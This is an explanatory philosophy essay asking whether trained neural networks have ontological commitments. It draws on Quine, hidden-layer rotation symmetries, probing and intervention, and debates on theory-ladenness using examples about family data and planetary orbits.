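# Whether trained neural networks have ontological commitments, and how anyone could tell

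## What an ontological commitment is, and why weights do not state one

Ontology is the study of what exists, including whether there are numbers as well as people and protons, or properties as well as the things that have them. An ontological commitment of a theory is something that must exist for the theory to be true. For example, a chemist cannot consistently accept chemical theory and deny that there are molecules. Philosophers developed the idea for theories written in sentences, and it extends fairly easily to computer programs built from explicit rules. It is harder to apply to artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image recognisers, because a trained network is a long list of numbers and contains no sentences about molecules or anything else.

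Some writers conclude that a trained network has no ontology (the no-ontology claim). Others think it has one that people can infer from the network's behaviour and inner workings but can never read directly from its weights (the indirectness claim). Choosing between these claims requires a fairly precise idea of what a commitment is and of how much the weights leave undetermined.

### Quine's test and its rival

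The best-known test comes from the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1948), in *On What There Is*. It begins by putting the theory into logical notation. Logicians write "there is at least one thing x such that" as ∃x, and they call the x that follows a bound variable: it stands in for whatever things the theory ranges over. One of Quine's examples is "Some dogs are white", which becomes

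∃x (Dog(x) ∧ White(x))

or, in words, there is at least one thing that is a dog and is white. For this to be true, the things that x ranges over must include a white dog. They need not include doghood or whiteness, so the sentence commits a speaker to white dogs and not to properties. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" is another matter, because there the things in the range have to be species, which are abstract. Quine allowed a way out: anyone who can rephrase the sentence so that it no longer refers to species sheds the commitment. Names on their own carry none, which is why a person can say that Pegasus does not exist without needing Pegasus. And the test only establishes what a theory requires. Whether the world supplies it is a separate question.

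Quine's test misses some commitments. For ∃x Parent(x), "there is at least one parent", to be true, the variable has to range over a parent but need not range over any children, although nobody can be a parent without a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* treats this as a real counterexample and contrasts Quine's test with an entailment account, on which a theory is committed to whatever its truth entails, including the children in this case. But people who disagree about what exists will often disagree about what entails what, so the account may be right about what commitment is and still give no neutral procedure for finding a theory's commitments.

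The kind of entailment also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ontological Commitment*, Devitt, Jackson and Peacock all endorse a criterion on which a theory is committed to whatever exists in every possible world where the theory is true. If numbers exist necessarily, this criterion commits every theory to them, including a theory that denies they exist. Krämer, in *Implicit Commitment in Theory Choice*, objects more generally that criteria of this kind give implausible results for theories that disagree about entailment itself.

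The entailment account is still the more useful of the two for neural networks. Quine's test cannot be applied to a network, because a network has no variables, but we can at least ask what would have to exist for the network's answers, or whatever it relies on to produce them, to be correct.

### Programs with a written vocabulary, and networks without one

The word "ontology" has several meanings, and arguments about machines switch between them. Metaphysicians use it for what really exists. Knowledge engineers use it for a file that lists classes such as Animal, Dog and Person, relations such as Owns, and rules that connect them. For them, an "ontological commitment" is an agreement to use the shared vocabulary consistently. AI researchers often mean the kinds of things, properties and relations that a mind or machine treats as making up its domain, whether or not the world contains them.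 Nineteenth-century astronomers who calculated with the planet Vulcan had Vulcan in their ontology in this sense, though there is no such planet. The dispute about neural networks is also about this third sense, the categories a system reasons with, which might be ones that no engineer wrote down and no metaphysician would accept.

Programs in the older tradition of symbolic AI reason with sentences that their programmers wrote. A billing program for a veterinary clinic might contain these two:

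Dog(rex)

∀x (Dog(x) → ∃y (Person(y) ∧ Owns(y, x)))

Suppose a program states that Rex is a dog and that every dog has a person who owns it. The program can then derive that somebody owns Rex. By Quine's test, it is committed to the existence of at least one dog and at least one person, because its variables must range over them for its statements to be true. If Rex is a stray, the second statement is false, and anyone can point to the line that contains it.

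The symbols alone do not give the billing program its commitments. If we replace Dog with G17 and Owns with G18 throughout, the program derives the same conclusions as before. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "uninterpreted theories say nothing and have no ontological commitments." The program has commitments because its programmers gave the symbols meanings and recorded them where others could find them. Quine came to doubt that even this fixes what words refer to.

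Now suppose the clinic replaces the program with a neural network that predicts the bill from a few numbers about the visit. The network consists of units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after applying a simple nonlinear function. The weights stay the same from one visit to the next. The numbers that the units compute for a particular visit are called activations, and a layer between the input and the output is called a hidden layer. The weights typically start out random and are then adjusted by training, not written by hand. Training runs the network on many examples, computes a single number, the loss, that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

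The designers do interpret the network's inputs and outputs. They decide that the third input is the animal's age and that the output is a sum in dollars. The outputs therefore carry commitments by entailment, because a predicted bill can be right only if there was a visit to charge for. Nobody has assigned a meaning to anything in between. A weight of 0.37 between two hidden units is like G17 without its documentation, but it also lacks G17's grammatical context, a sentence that marks G17 as a word for a kind of thing.

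### One game, two sets of categories

Could outward behaviour fill the gap? Not always, and Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* contains a card game that makes the difficulty easy to see. Nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, lie face up between two players, who take them in turn. The first to hold three cards that add up to 15 wins. Simon called the game number scrabble, and he pointed out that it is noughts and crosses in disguise. The link is a magic square:

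```
4  9  2
3  5  7
8  1  6
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15, and they are the eight lines of the square. So taking the 4 is the same move as marking the top left corner.

Suppose the opponent already holds 3 and 8. One player adds them, gets 11, and takes the 4 to block. Another player, who thinks only of the grid, sees two marks in the left-hand column and fills the third cell. Both make the same move, and a record of a thousand games between such players need not contain any move that shows who was adding and who was looking for lines.

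Changing the rules affects the adder and the grid player differently. If the winning total becomes 16, the adder plays much as before, but the grid player has to learn eight winning triples, such as 1, 6 and 9, none of which forms a line. If instead the diagonals stop counting, the grid player has almost nothing to learn, while the adder has to learn that 4 + 5 + 6 and 2 + 5 + 8 no longer win, although the other six ways of making 15 still do. The adder can also tell at once which of two moves is the larger number, while the grid player can tell at once which cells are neighbours.

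Some new questions do not separate them. The even numbers occupy the four corners of the square, so "is it even?" and "is it a corner?" have the same answer for every possible move. An observer who saw a player treat 2, 4, 6 and 8 alike would not know whether the player was grouping them as even numbers or as corners.

A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from limited data in some ways and not others. If both players see one win under unknown new rules, with the cards 1, 6 and 9, the adder will probably guess that the winning total is now 16, whereas the grid player will look for a pattern of cells. Good play in the old game is poor evidence of which bias a player has. For the same reason, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) does not assume that a system with perfect accuracy must have a world model, meaning an internal state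 that tracks the state of the domain and that the system uses to produce its outputs.

Even "the grid player" may cover people who differ in which of the grid's relations they can recall quickly. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of the same book, Simon imagined asking people who had memorised the magic square which number is to the right of 3, which is just below 5, and which is diagonally up and to the right of 3. He expected the last answer to take substantially longer than the first. The times should hardly differ if people stored the square as something like a photograph. But if they stored it as a list of three rows, they could read along a row quickly, and would have to match two lists item by item to answer a question that crosses rows.

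### A hidden layer that can turn without changing the answers

With a network one can look inside, and it is natural to hope that the hidden units will settle what questions from outside leave open. A very small network is enough to spoil this hope in its simplest form. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinear function, and Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, write it as

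ŷ = W₂W₁x

Here x is the input, W₁ holds the weights that turn it into the hidden activations h = W₁x, and W₂ holds the weights that turn those into the output ŷ. Let the two inputs be the numbers of dogs and cats at the clinic, and let the task be to output the total number of animals and the surplus of dogs over cats. These weights do it:

```
W₁ = [ 1   0 ]      W₂ = [ 1   1 ]
     [ 0   1 ]           [ 1  -1 ]
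```

With 10 dogs and 5 cats, the hidden activations are 10 and 5, and the outputs are 15 and 5. Anyone inspecting this network would label the first hidden unit "dogs" and the second "cats".

Now rotate the hidden layer by about 53 degrees. The rotation matrix R has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Multiply the first layer by R and let the second layer undo it, which means multiplying W₂ by the inverse of R:

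```
RW₁ = [ 0.6  -0.8 ]      W₂R⁻¹ = [ -0.2   1.4 ]
      [ 0.8   0.6 ]              [  1.4   0.2 ]
```

All eight weights have changed, but the rotation and its inverse cancel, so W₂R⁻¹RW₁ equals W₂W₁ and the outputs are the same for every input.

| Dogs, cats | Hidden units before | Hidden units after | Outputs of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5 | 10, 5 | 2, 11 | 15, 5 |
| 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 3, 4 | 5, 5 |
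| 0, 5 | 0, 5 | −4, 3 | 5, −5 |

The first hidden unit now carries 0.6 times the dogs minus 0.8 times the cats, which is not a count of anything and can be negative. Nothing was special about 53 degrees, either, so there are infinitely many such networks, and neither training examples nor test examples could favour one over another. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, draw the consequence from the same construction: in a linear network a single unit could represent any arbitrary feature while the outputs stay put. ("Feature" here means a property that the network represents, though researchers also use the word for the internal pattern.)

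Braun and colleagues go further by allowing any invertible matrix, including ones that stretch and shear, rather than only rotations. They demonstrated this with weights they calculated instead of training a network. They chose weights that perfectly solved a task of placing items in a hierarchy, while the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

The rotated network still contains the number of dogs, as 0.6 times the first hidden unit plus 0.8 times the second. For the first row of the table, that gives 1.2 + 8.8 = 10. Researchers find such combinations with a probe, a small model that they train to predict some property of the world from a network's activations. A probe trained on the original network would read only the first unit, so on the rotated network it would output 2 dogs instead of 10. Braun and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they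 let a network drift among equally good solutions. A probe fitted at the start soon stopped working, though the network's outputs had not changed. A newly trained probe would work again, but it would work equally well for cats, for the total, or for 0.6 dogs minus 0.8 cats, since the hidden layer contains all of them. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is present, but it is weak evidence of which of these quantities, if any, is the network's own category.

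An intervention is a stricter test, in which the activations are deliberately changed to see whether the output changes as an interpretation predicts. In the original network, raising the first hidden unit by 1 raises both outputs by 1, as one extra dog should. In the rotated network, the same change moves the outputs by −0.2 and 1.4, which is the effect of adding 0.6 of a dog and removing 0.8 of a cat. Raising the first unit by 0.6 and the second by 0.8 does add exactly one dog. The interpretation "dogs" therefore still applies to a direction in the rotated network's hidden layer, but no longer to the first unit alone.

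The rotation also preserves some geometry. The first two visits in the table lie about 7.07 apart in the hidden layer both before and after it. Braun and colleagues prove that among the solutions whose error grows least when random noise disturbs the weights, the hidden layers can differ only by rotations and reflections. In these solutions, how similar the network makes any two inputs depends on the training data alone, which rules out an elephant. The hidden layer's freedom to vary is large, but how large depends on what training rewards besides right answers.

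### What a nonlinear function takes away

Practical networks are nonlinear, often because they apply the ReLU function to each hidden unit. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It doesn't change the outputs of the original clinic network, whose hidden units hold counts, which are never negative. In the rotated network, five cats and no dogs give hidden activations of −4 and 3, which ReLU turns into 0 and 3. Without the −4, the second layer can't undo the rotation, so the outputs are 4.2 and 0.6 instead of 5 and −5.

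Brown and colleagues found that retraining later layers did not repair the damage from randomly rotating earlier ones in an image classifier that had reached 92% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. They rotated a layer at random, froze it, and retrained everything after it, then repeated the procedure layer by layer. The errors rose about as much as if those layers had never been trained. The same paper found that networks trained from different random starting points do not learn the same units, so no single set of directions is required, even though an arbitrary set does not work.

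Two kinds of change to the weights still leave the network's function the same. One can reorder the hidden units, provided their outgoing weights move with them, and this works for any nonlinear function applied identically to each unit. The number of possible orderings for a layer of 1,000 units has 2,568 digits. With ReLU, one can also double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, since doubling ReLU's input doubles its output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that such rescaling fails for other common functions, including sigmoid and tanh. For tanh, the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists only a change of sign. These changes are much less troubling than rotation, because a unit that represents the number of dogs is still about dogs after its value is doubled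 or its position in the layer changes.

That gives us more reason to study individual units in such layers, and there is evidence that this is sometimes worthwhile. *Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many units in an image network matched a concept that people have a word for, and then rotated the layer. The rotated layer distinguished images just as well, but the number of matching units fell as the rotation grew. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the test on newer networks and found no such fall in layers without a nonlinear function. In one network the number even rose. The nonlinearity, rather than a general tendency of networks to favor human concepts, seems to align the concepts with the units.

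It is less clear how far this helps with large models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out that even where the units are special directions, a network may represent a property by a combination of several units. And some parts of a modern language model have no special directions. One example is attention, the component that lets the model relate one word to another. Zhao and colleagues show that one can apply any invertible matrix to one set of attention weights and compensate in another set, much as in the clinic network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives another example, the residual stream, which is the running total that the model's layers read from and add to.

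A network's hidden activations can also be changed without a rotation while its predictions stay the same. Braun and colleagues adjusted a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. More simply, they also added hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. In the clinic network, such a unit with incoming weights of 1 and 0 would hold the exact number of dogs on every visit, and any probe would find that number there. Only an intervention would show that the network doesn't use it, since both outputs would stay the same if the unit were set to zero or a million.

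## The claim that neural networks have no ontology, and the case of family data

Few of the people who say that neural networks have no ontology set out to study neural networks. They were asking whether science needs theories, how to simulate a society, or how to get a computer to understand a customer's letter, and ontology came up on the way. Put together, their remarks amount to roughly this argument:

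1. A system has an ontology only if some of its parts stand for things, properties or relations.
2. People give such meanings to a network's inputs and outputs, and to nothing in between.
3. The network predicts well all the same, so it does not need meanings in between.
4. Therefore a trained network has no ontology, apart from the labels on its inputs and outputs.

The conclusion doesn't follow. A hidden unit can encode the number of dogs at a clinic, and the bill can depend on that unit, even if nobody has labelled it. If nobody assigned the unit a meaning, we can conclude only that any meaning it has must be discovered.

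This no-ontology claim is distinct from the neutrality claim, the claim about method that machine learning presupposes no particular ontology. Either could be true without the other. A researcher with no view about who belongs to a family might train a network that ends up sorting households into kinds. Another might leave grandparents out of the data on principle and get a network that sorts nothing into kinds. Someone who thinks that networks have no ontology can also accept the indirectness claim, that people must infer whatever ontology a network has, but only as vacuously true, since there would be no ontology to infer.

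### Newton with a learning machine

To predict where Mars will be next month, a scientist normally starts from a theory of bodies and forces, adds some observations and deduces the answer, so the prediction comes with an account of the objects involved. A learning machine makes predictions without such a theory. Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, call its results "naked predictions", meaning "numbers stripped of any ontological interpretation". They insist that the machine offers no interpretation at all, not even an unfamiliar one or one that will emerge once somebody cleans up the data, because only the first and last layers of a network mean anything to us, while training adjusts the states in between numerically, with no regard for concepts.

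Giles Hooker, a statistician, and Cliff Hooker, a philosopher, are interested in scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe what exists beyond our observations. If naked prediction can do everything that theories do, science could drop its theories, and with them any guidance about what exists. The Hookers look for something that only a theory can provide, but the advantages they find are mostly ones of convenience. For example, an astronomer who knows the force that holds our solar system together can start making predictions about another one immediately, but enough data about the other system would yield the same predictions.

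The Hookers find one possible exception in systems whose behaviour can change form abruptly after an arbitrarily small disturbance. Computers round their numbers, so they may miss the disturbance. The Hookers do not consider this argument conclusive, and it would count equally against a computer running Newton's equations. They still defend theories, because they think understanding what exists is valuable in itself.

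Their most useful passage on this question is a thought experiment in which Newton has failed to work out the law of gravity but has a learning machine and the astronomical data. He can open the machine and compare its internal states for different planets and moons. The Hookers think he would not find the inverse-square law, on which doubling the distance between two bodies cuts their attraction to a quarter. He would more likely find a tangle of numerical relationships that took hundreds of pages to print and that only the machine could use.

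They describe this tangle as a "wholly uninterpretable, hence inaccessible, representation of gravity". That is an odd thing to find inside a device that offers no ontological interpretation at all. If it represents gravity, then the machine's states are about something, and Newton's trouble is that he cannot get at it. The Hookers come close to this point themselves when they imagine a Martian who is comfortable with the hundreds of pages, and ask whether the Martian has an interpretable model. They leave the question open. But if the answer is yes, then "uninterpretable" only ever meant "uninterpretable by us", and the example supports the indirectness claim against the no-ontology claim. (What a network in this position really learns is an empirical matter, which experiments with simulated orbits have since tested.)

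The Hookers also qualify the neutrality claim. Somebody still has to pick the prediction task, choose the algorithm, specify the inputs and outputs and collect the data, and they admit that this involves interpretation. They suspect that people could not avoid these choices, even in principle, by feeding the machine all possible data of every kind. They still maintain, more modestly, that once people have fixed the inputs and outputs, nobody needs an intelligible account of how one leads to the other.

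### Networks that know nothing in advance

The computational social scientists Polhill and Salt (2017) state the no-ontology claim most plainly, writing in *The importance of ontological structure* that "neural networks don't have an ontology at all" apart from the labels on their inputs and outputs. They were comparing networks with agent-based models, simulations that contain a separate software object for each person, household or firm, and rules for how these behave. Anyone can open such a program and see what kinds of thing it contains. Their remark about networks is not simple praise, because their chapter argues that fitting data well is not enough to validate a model.

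Elsewhere in the chapter they write that networks have "the absolute minimum" of ontological structure, which is a weaker claim than that they have none. They also grant that arranging units into layers embodies an assumption, though in their view a weak one that only affects how wiggly a curve the network can fit. So even the boldest version of the claim has two exceptions, the labels and the architecture.

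Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *Making AI Meaningful Again*, call networks "agnostic" if they rely on no prior knowledge of the task or of the situations in which it arises. (This is Barry Smith, who works on formal ontologies, not Brian Cantwell Smith, whose view comes next.) They write that models like a 2017 translation network "have no knowledge of anything at all", and they regard this as a defect. They propose combining networks with the kind of ontology that knowledge engineers use, such as Basic Formal Ontology, a list of very general categories like object, process and property that some 300 projects share.

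One of Landgrebe and Smith's examples is a German sentence about ordering somebody called Mehl to run. In January 2019 Google Translate rendered it as "We have ordered flour to run", because *Mehl* is also the German word for flour. They themselves attribute the error to a shortage of training examples in which a surname appears without a title. A child who knew *Mehl* only as the word for flour might make the same mistake, and nobody would conclude that the child had no categories. Current language models routinely handle sentences like this, which weakens the example further, though good translation doesn't prove that a model has an ontology either.

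Landgrebe and Smith also make an exception to neutrality. A company might train a self-driving car on the driving of mature women and leave out that of teenage boys. The engineers would then be using prior knowledge to choose their data, which Landgrebe and Smith consider a minimal use. Family data raises the question of whether such use is always minimal.

### Cantwell Smith's islands

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing who died in 2025, drew a different conclusion from the same contrast between symbolic programs and networks. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), quoted at length in Keer's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), he argues that symbolic AI failed at most tasks because it assumed a world of "discrete, well-defined, mesoscale objects" (middle-sized ones, like dogs and chairs) in unambiguous relations. In his view, the world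 mostly isn't like that, and deep learning does better because it starts below the level of such objects.

His example is the islands of Georgian Bay in Ontario. According to a review in the London Review of Books, he compares a map of the bay, on which each island has a clear outline, with an aerial photograph that also shows the rock under the water. The photograph makes it much harder to say where an island ends, or how many there are.

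A few made-up numbers show why the count is so fragile. Suppose that a surveyor measures the height of the rock at five points along a line, in metres above the water:

```
2.0   -0.1   1.0   -3.0   0.2
```

That makes three islands. If the water falls by 20 centimetres, the first two join up and there are two islands. If it rises by 30 centimetres instead, the third goes under, leaving the first two as separate islands. The rock is the same in each case. Somebody would have to decide what counts as an island before a symbolic program could reason about islands. A network could use the five heights and the water level to predict accurately where a boat will run aground, without containing anything that corresponds to a count of islands.

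Cantwell Smith holds that dividing the world into objects is "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise", a line from his book that Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026). So he thinks a network's inner states contain detail too fine for our words, whereas the Hookers find no interpretation in them. Taylor reports in *The Implications of Second-Wave AI and Deep Learning* that Cantwell Smith also thought the success of such systems sheds light on the underlying nature of the world. If programs that assume clear-cut objects fail at vision, and networks that don't assume them succeed, perhaps the world does not come already divided into such objects.

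This is a suggestive but weak argument about the world. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, warns scientists who use machine learning that many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same relationships in data, so predicting well does not show which mechanism is at work. The same caution applies to the structure of the world in general. Networks are also extremely good at chess, where the pieces and squares are discrete and well defined, so their success is compatible with both kinds of world. It does show, as a point about method, that a system need not start with ready-made objects to cope with photographs.

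Cantwell Smith denied that neural networks take objects to be objects at all. He illustrated the point with an ordinary computer copying a file to a USB stick. If a trickster swaps the stick for another just before the copying starts, the computer copies the file regardless. According to Cantwell Smith, it not only fails to notice the swap but has no means of distinguishing a particular stick from whatever happens to satisfy the description "the stick in the drive".

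Having the computer check the serial number would not solve the problem, because the trickster can copy that too. The computer would still be dealing with whatever satisfies a description, only a longer one. People also fall for perfect duplicates, but on Cantwell Smith's account, a person who finds out about the swap will say that the file is on the wrong stick. The person was trying to deal with one particular thing and lets the facts about that thing overrule the description. He also requires that the difference between right and wrong matter to the system and that the system take itself to be a knower. He reserves "judgment" for what meets this standard and calls what computers do "reckoning".

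Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a friendly opponent of Cantwell Smith's at Toronto, disagreed that networks fall short. He held that chatbots understand what they are saying in the same way as we do. The standard is also far stricter than the question about ontology requires. A system could sort rocks into islands and shallows, and steer boats by the result, without caring about islands. Cantwell Smith would deny that it takes islands to be objects, but islands could still be among the categories it works with. His denial is therefore a different claim from Polhill and Salt's, and it does not depend on missing labels.

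Mitchell adds that language models receive the world "on a silver platter". They learn from text, and the people who wrote it had already divided the world into islands, sticks and families. This affects the neutrality claim because the models do not start from anything like the five heights.

### Who counts as family

A philosopher replying to Polhill and Salt tests the neutrality claim on a case with disputed categories, predicting children's school results from facts about their families. People disagree about whether a child can have more than two parents, whether a separated father's new partner is family, and whether a group needs social or legal recognition to be a family. A social scientist might well prefer to predict grades without taking sides.

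With ordinary statistics this is difficult. A simple linear regression might be

grades = w × (number of parents at home) + b

where the data determine w and b. The weight w has a clear meaning, the change in predicted grades for each extra parent, but only because somebody has already decided who is a parent and what counts as being at home. The usual alternatives to neural networks in machine learning, such as decision trees, also tend to need hand-picked variables like "divorced parents" or "hours spent with grandparents". A network can work from much rawer material. Researchers could give it the text messages that members of a household send each other, or answers to open-ended survey questions, without first sorting any of it into types of family. To that extent the reply agrees with Polhill and Salt: networks let a researcher avoid assumptions that other methods force into the open.

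But someone has to collect the messages. If a research assistant collects messages from parents and grandparents but leaves out the parents' friends, because friends are not family, the network will learn from data that already reflect a view of what a family is. The problem is worse with survey data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, research teams competed to predict outcomes such as children's grade averages, grit and material hardship from a long-running study of American families. At least one team used a neural network. The data came from interviews with the mother, the father, the child and a "primary caregiver", so the people who designed the survey had already chosen which family roles the network would learn about.

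An invented example shows how hard a limit this can set. Suppose that the survey records only the first two columns of numbers for these children, and that the network has to predict the last:

| Child | Parents at home | Parents' help with homework (hours a week) | Grandmother's help (hours a week) | Grade average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.4 |

The inputs for Ada and Ben are the same, 1 and 2. A network computes its output from its inputs, so it must predict the same grade for both. If training minimises the squared error, the best prediction is 3.0, which is wrong by 0.6 each time. Extra layers or more training won't help, but adding the grandmother to the inputs would.

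Real surveys contain many more questions, which makes the limit less strict. Ada's mother may have told the interviewer that she works evenings, which she can do because the grandmother is there. A network might use this answer to recover part of what the survey left out. In that case the researchers' idea of a family would not determine what the network learns about Ada's. This is the best point in favour of networks in the example, although it depends on whether the data happens to include an answer that reflects the grandmother's presence.

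The omission matters even if nobody sees a drop in accuracy. Researchers measure accuracy on held-back cases from the same survey, which also leave out the grandmothers. If the predictions are poor, the researchers may report that family circumstances have little to do with grades, when they have only tested whether *parents'* circumstances do. That report assumes that family means parents, and it can be wrong even if the network contains no category of family.

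Machine learning generally performed disappointingly in the challenge. Predictive success is a premise of the no-ontology argument, and for family data we can't take even that premise for granted.

### What a one-way network cannot learn

The architecture of a network can also carry assumptions, and some of them concern more than wiggliness. The reply to Polhill and Salt uses the example of an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that reads its inputs in order and updates an internal state after each. Leaving out the details, with three inputs the states are

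h₁ = f(x₁)

h₂ = f(h₁, x₂)

h₃ = f(h₂, x₃)

Suppose researchers want to model how a company reaches a decision. They enter the leading manager's views as x₁, the departmental managers' views as x₂ and the marketing department's views as x₃. Whatever the weights, the state h₁ cannot reflect what the departmental managers think, although h₂ can reflect what the leading manager thinks. If the leading manager simply goes along with the others, the network cannot encode that in h₁. The one-way order might be quite reasonable for share prices, where later values presumably do not influence earlier ones.

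How much harm the one-way order does depends on what the researchers want from the network. The last state, h₃, draws on all three inputs, so if they only want to predict the company's final decision, the network can learn that the leading manager's opinion tends to match the departmental managers', and the order may do no harm. The restriction matters when they use the earlier states for predictions, or examine the network's internal workings to find out who depends on whom. If they then concluded that influence in the company flows downwards, that conclusion would come from the order they had built into the network.

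The same thing happens with language. In "The bank was muddy", a one-way network has to encode "bank" before it reaches the word that shows which sort of bank it is. Language models that write one word at a time have this restriction at every position, although they can use "muddy" at later positions.

Other choices of architecture commit a researcher to much less. The choice of nonlinear function affected accuracy in the Fragile Families Challenge, but it has no obvious connection to families. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can learn from the data how strongly each input should bear on another, so the researcher has less to decide in advance. But they learn whatever lowers the loss. A child's grade average consists of the grades in separate subjects, a relation philosophers would call ontological dependence. The average may also go along with the number of books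 at home, which they would call a mere correlation. A transformer could use both the grades and the number of books to predict the average, and nothing in its training would require it to treat the two relations differently.

### Does machine learning need a theory of its subject?

The family example shows that assumptions can get into a neural network. Whether they must is a separate question, which philosophers of science debate as theory-ladenness. In *Machine learning and theory-ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2026) argue against a common view that every scientific use of machine learning depends on theory from start to finish. By theory they mean knowledge of the field being studied, including its vocabulary and background assumptions. They accept that scientists need this knowledge to use a model, but deny that anyone needs it to build one.

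For contrast they take the SIR model of epidemics, which divides a population into people who can still catch a disease (S), people who have it and can pass it on (I), and people who have recovered or died (R). With S, I and R as shares of the population, the standard equations are

```
dS/dt = -βSI
dI/dt =  βSI - γI
dR/dt =  γI
```

Here β sets how fast the disease spreads and γ how fast infected people recover or die. The equations include the product SI because a new case requires an infected person to meet a susceptible one. Writing these equations required a view about what an epidemic consists of, but engineers can build a network that predicts next week's cases from this week's without one. The procedure that adjusts the network's weights is the same one an engineer would use to predict share prices.

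Termine and his colleagues call steps like this "theory-indifferent", meaning that people can carry them out without referring to any theory of the field. Their favourite example is an imagined network that finds signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. An engineer can retrain it to detect arthritis in knee scans, perhaps with small adjustments for resolution, without knowing anything about knees. By comparison, economists who borrowed the SIR model to describe how financial trouble spreads had to assume that it spreads much as a disease does, and making that assumption takes knowledge of finance.

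Termine and colleagues agree that datasets are full of theory, and they say that a model trained on one becomes "infected" with it. A network trained on the Fragile Families interviews would acquire the notion of a primary caregiver, even if the engineer who trained it never thought about caregivers. They maintain that building the model is still theory-indifferent, because other people usually prepare the data beforehand. This depends heavily on where one says that building begins. Starting after data preparation is reasonable for a philosopher interested in what engineers need to know, but a social scientist who hoped to avoid disputes about families would still face them at an earlier stage of the work. Pietsch drew a similar line in 2015, as Termine and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper. On Pietsch's view, researchers bring in outside theory when they decide which variables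 matter, but the method assumes nothing about how the variables are connected.

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, rejects the idea that any such method could be free of theory. Machine learning is induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and induction needs assumptions that the observations do not supply. Andrews supports this with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other on average if all possible patterns in the world are equally likely. Suppose we know whether Ada and Ben passed an exam and want to predict whether Cem did. If every combination of three results is equally likely, Cem is as likely to have passed as failed, whatever Ada and Ben's results, so any rule for predicting his result from theirs will be right half the time. To do better, a learner has to favour some patterns over others, and this preference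 is called an inductive bias.

This is correct, but an inductive bias need not be a theory of the field. The brain-scan network is convolutional, which means it looks for the same small patterns among neighbouring pixels everywhere in the image. If someone scrambled the pixels of every scan in the same way, no information would be lost, but the network would lose most of its advantage, because pixels that belong together would no longer be neighbours. Its bias is the assumption that nearby points tend to belong to the same thing. This is an assumption about what scans depict, but a thin one that involves no neuroscience and holds for knees as well as brains. So the engineer may need no theory of the brain, as Termine and colleagues say, and still have to assume something, as Andrews says.

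Both sides cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers used a good deal of biology. According to Andrews, the program receives comparisons between related proteins, which carry information about evolution, along with the known structures of similar proteins. Andrews thinks machine learning succeeds in science this way, by working openly with theory. Termine and colleagues treat AlphaFold as an exception that does not show that theory is necessary. They are right about that, because one success with theory cannot show that success without it is impossible. But AlphaFold's success counts against the idea that the best results come from leaving theory out.

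### Which of the claims survives

The general claim that machine learning is ontologically neutral is false. A researcher has to choose data and an architecture, and in the family and company examples those choices already settle some of what was in dispute. Still, a researcher who uses a network can assume less, sometimes much less, than one who uses a regression on hand-coded variables, and an engineer can often train a network without any theory of the field.

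This does not refute the no-ontology claim, because the assumptions found so far belong to researchers. A survey's column for fathers does not show that the trained network uses a category of fathers. Andrews comes closer to an answer, holding that the weights do represent features of the data, and so give the network an ontology, but only because people first gave the data a meaning. But neither Polhill and Salt nor the Hookers give a good reason to think there is no ontology between the labels. They infer this from the absence of assigned meanings, and that inference is invalid. A single network that tracked some category in its inner states and used it to produce answers would also refute the claim that no trained network has an ontology.

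Only the indirectness claim holds up, and it needs few assumptions. Weights carry no labels, so anyone interpreting them has to bring some concepts to the task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a related point. It calls the wish to understand machine-learning systems "in their ontology", free of all human bias, unfortunate, and holds that the investigator's own theory enters at every stage, from framing the problem to naming what is found.

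If researchers probed the Fragile Families network and found the number of parents at home, they would learn nearly nothing, since that number was among the inputs. It would be more interesting to train a network on a household's messages, with no labels for who is related to whom, and find an internal state that tracked who was actually bringing up the child. If changing that state also changed the predicted grades as a change of carer should, it would be hard to maintain that the network had no ontology beyond its labels.

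## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction with and without forces

Astronomers could predict the positions of planets accurately before anyone had a theory of gravity. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet travels along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and how the planet's speed changes. Later in the century, Isaac Newton explained the same orbits by a force between the planet and the sun. For one light planet orbiting a heavy sun, the two accounts predict the same positions, but only Newton's includes a force. A network that predicts orbits accurately might therefore have learned either account, or neither.

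Kepler's account needs the size and shape of the ellipse, the direction in which it points and the planet's place on it. It needs no masses and no forces. Newton's needs both, because it has the sun and the planet attract each other with a force of

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

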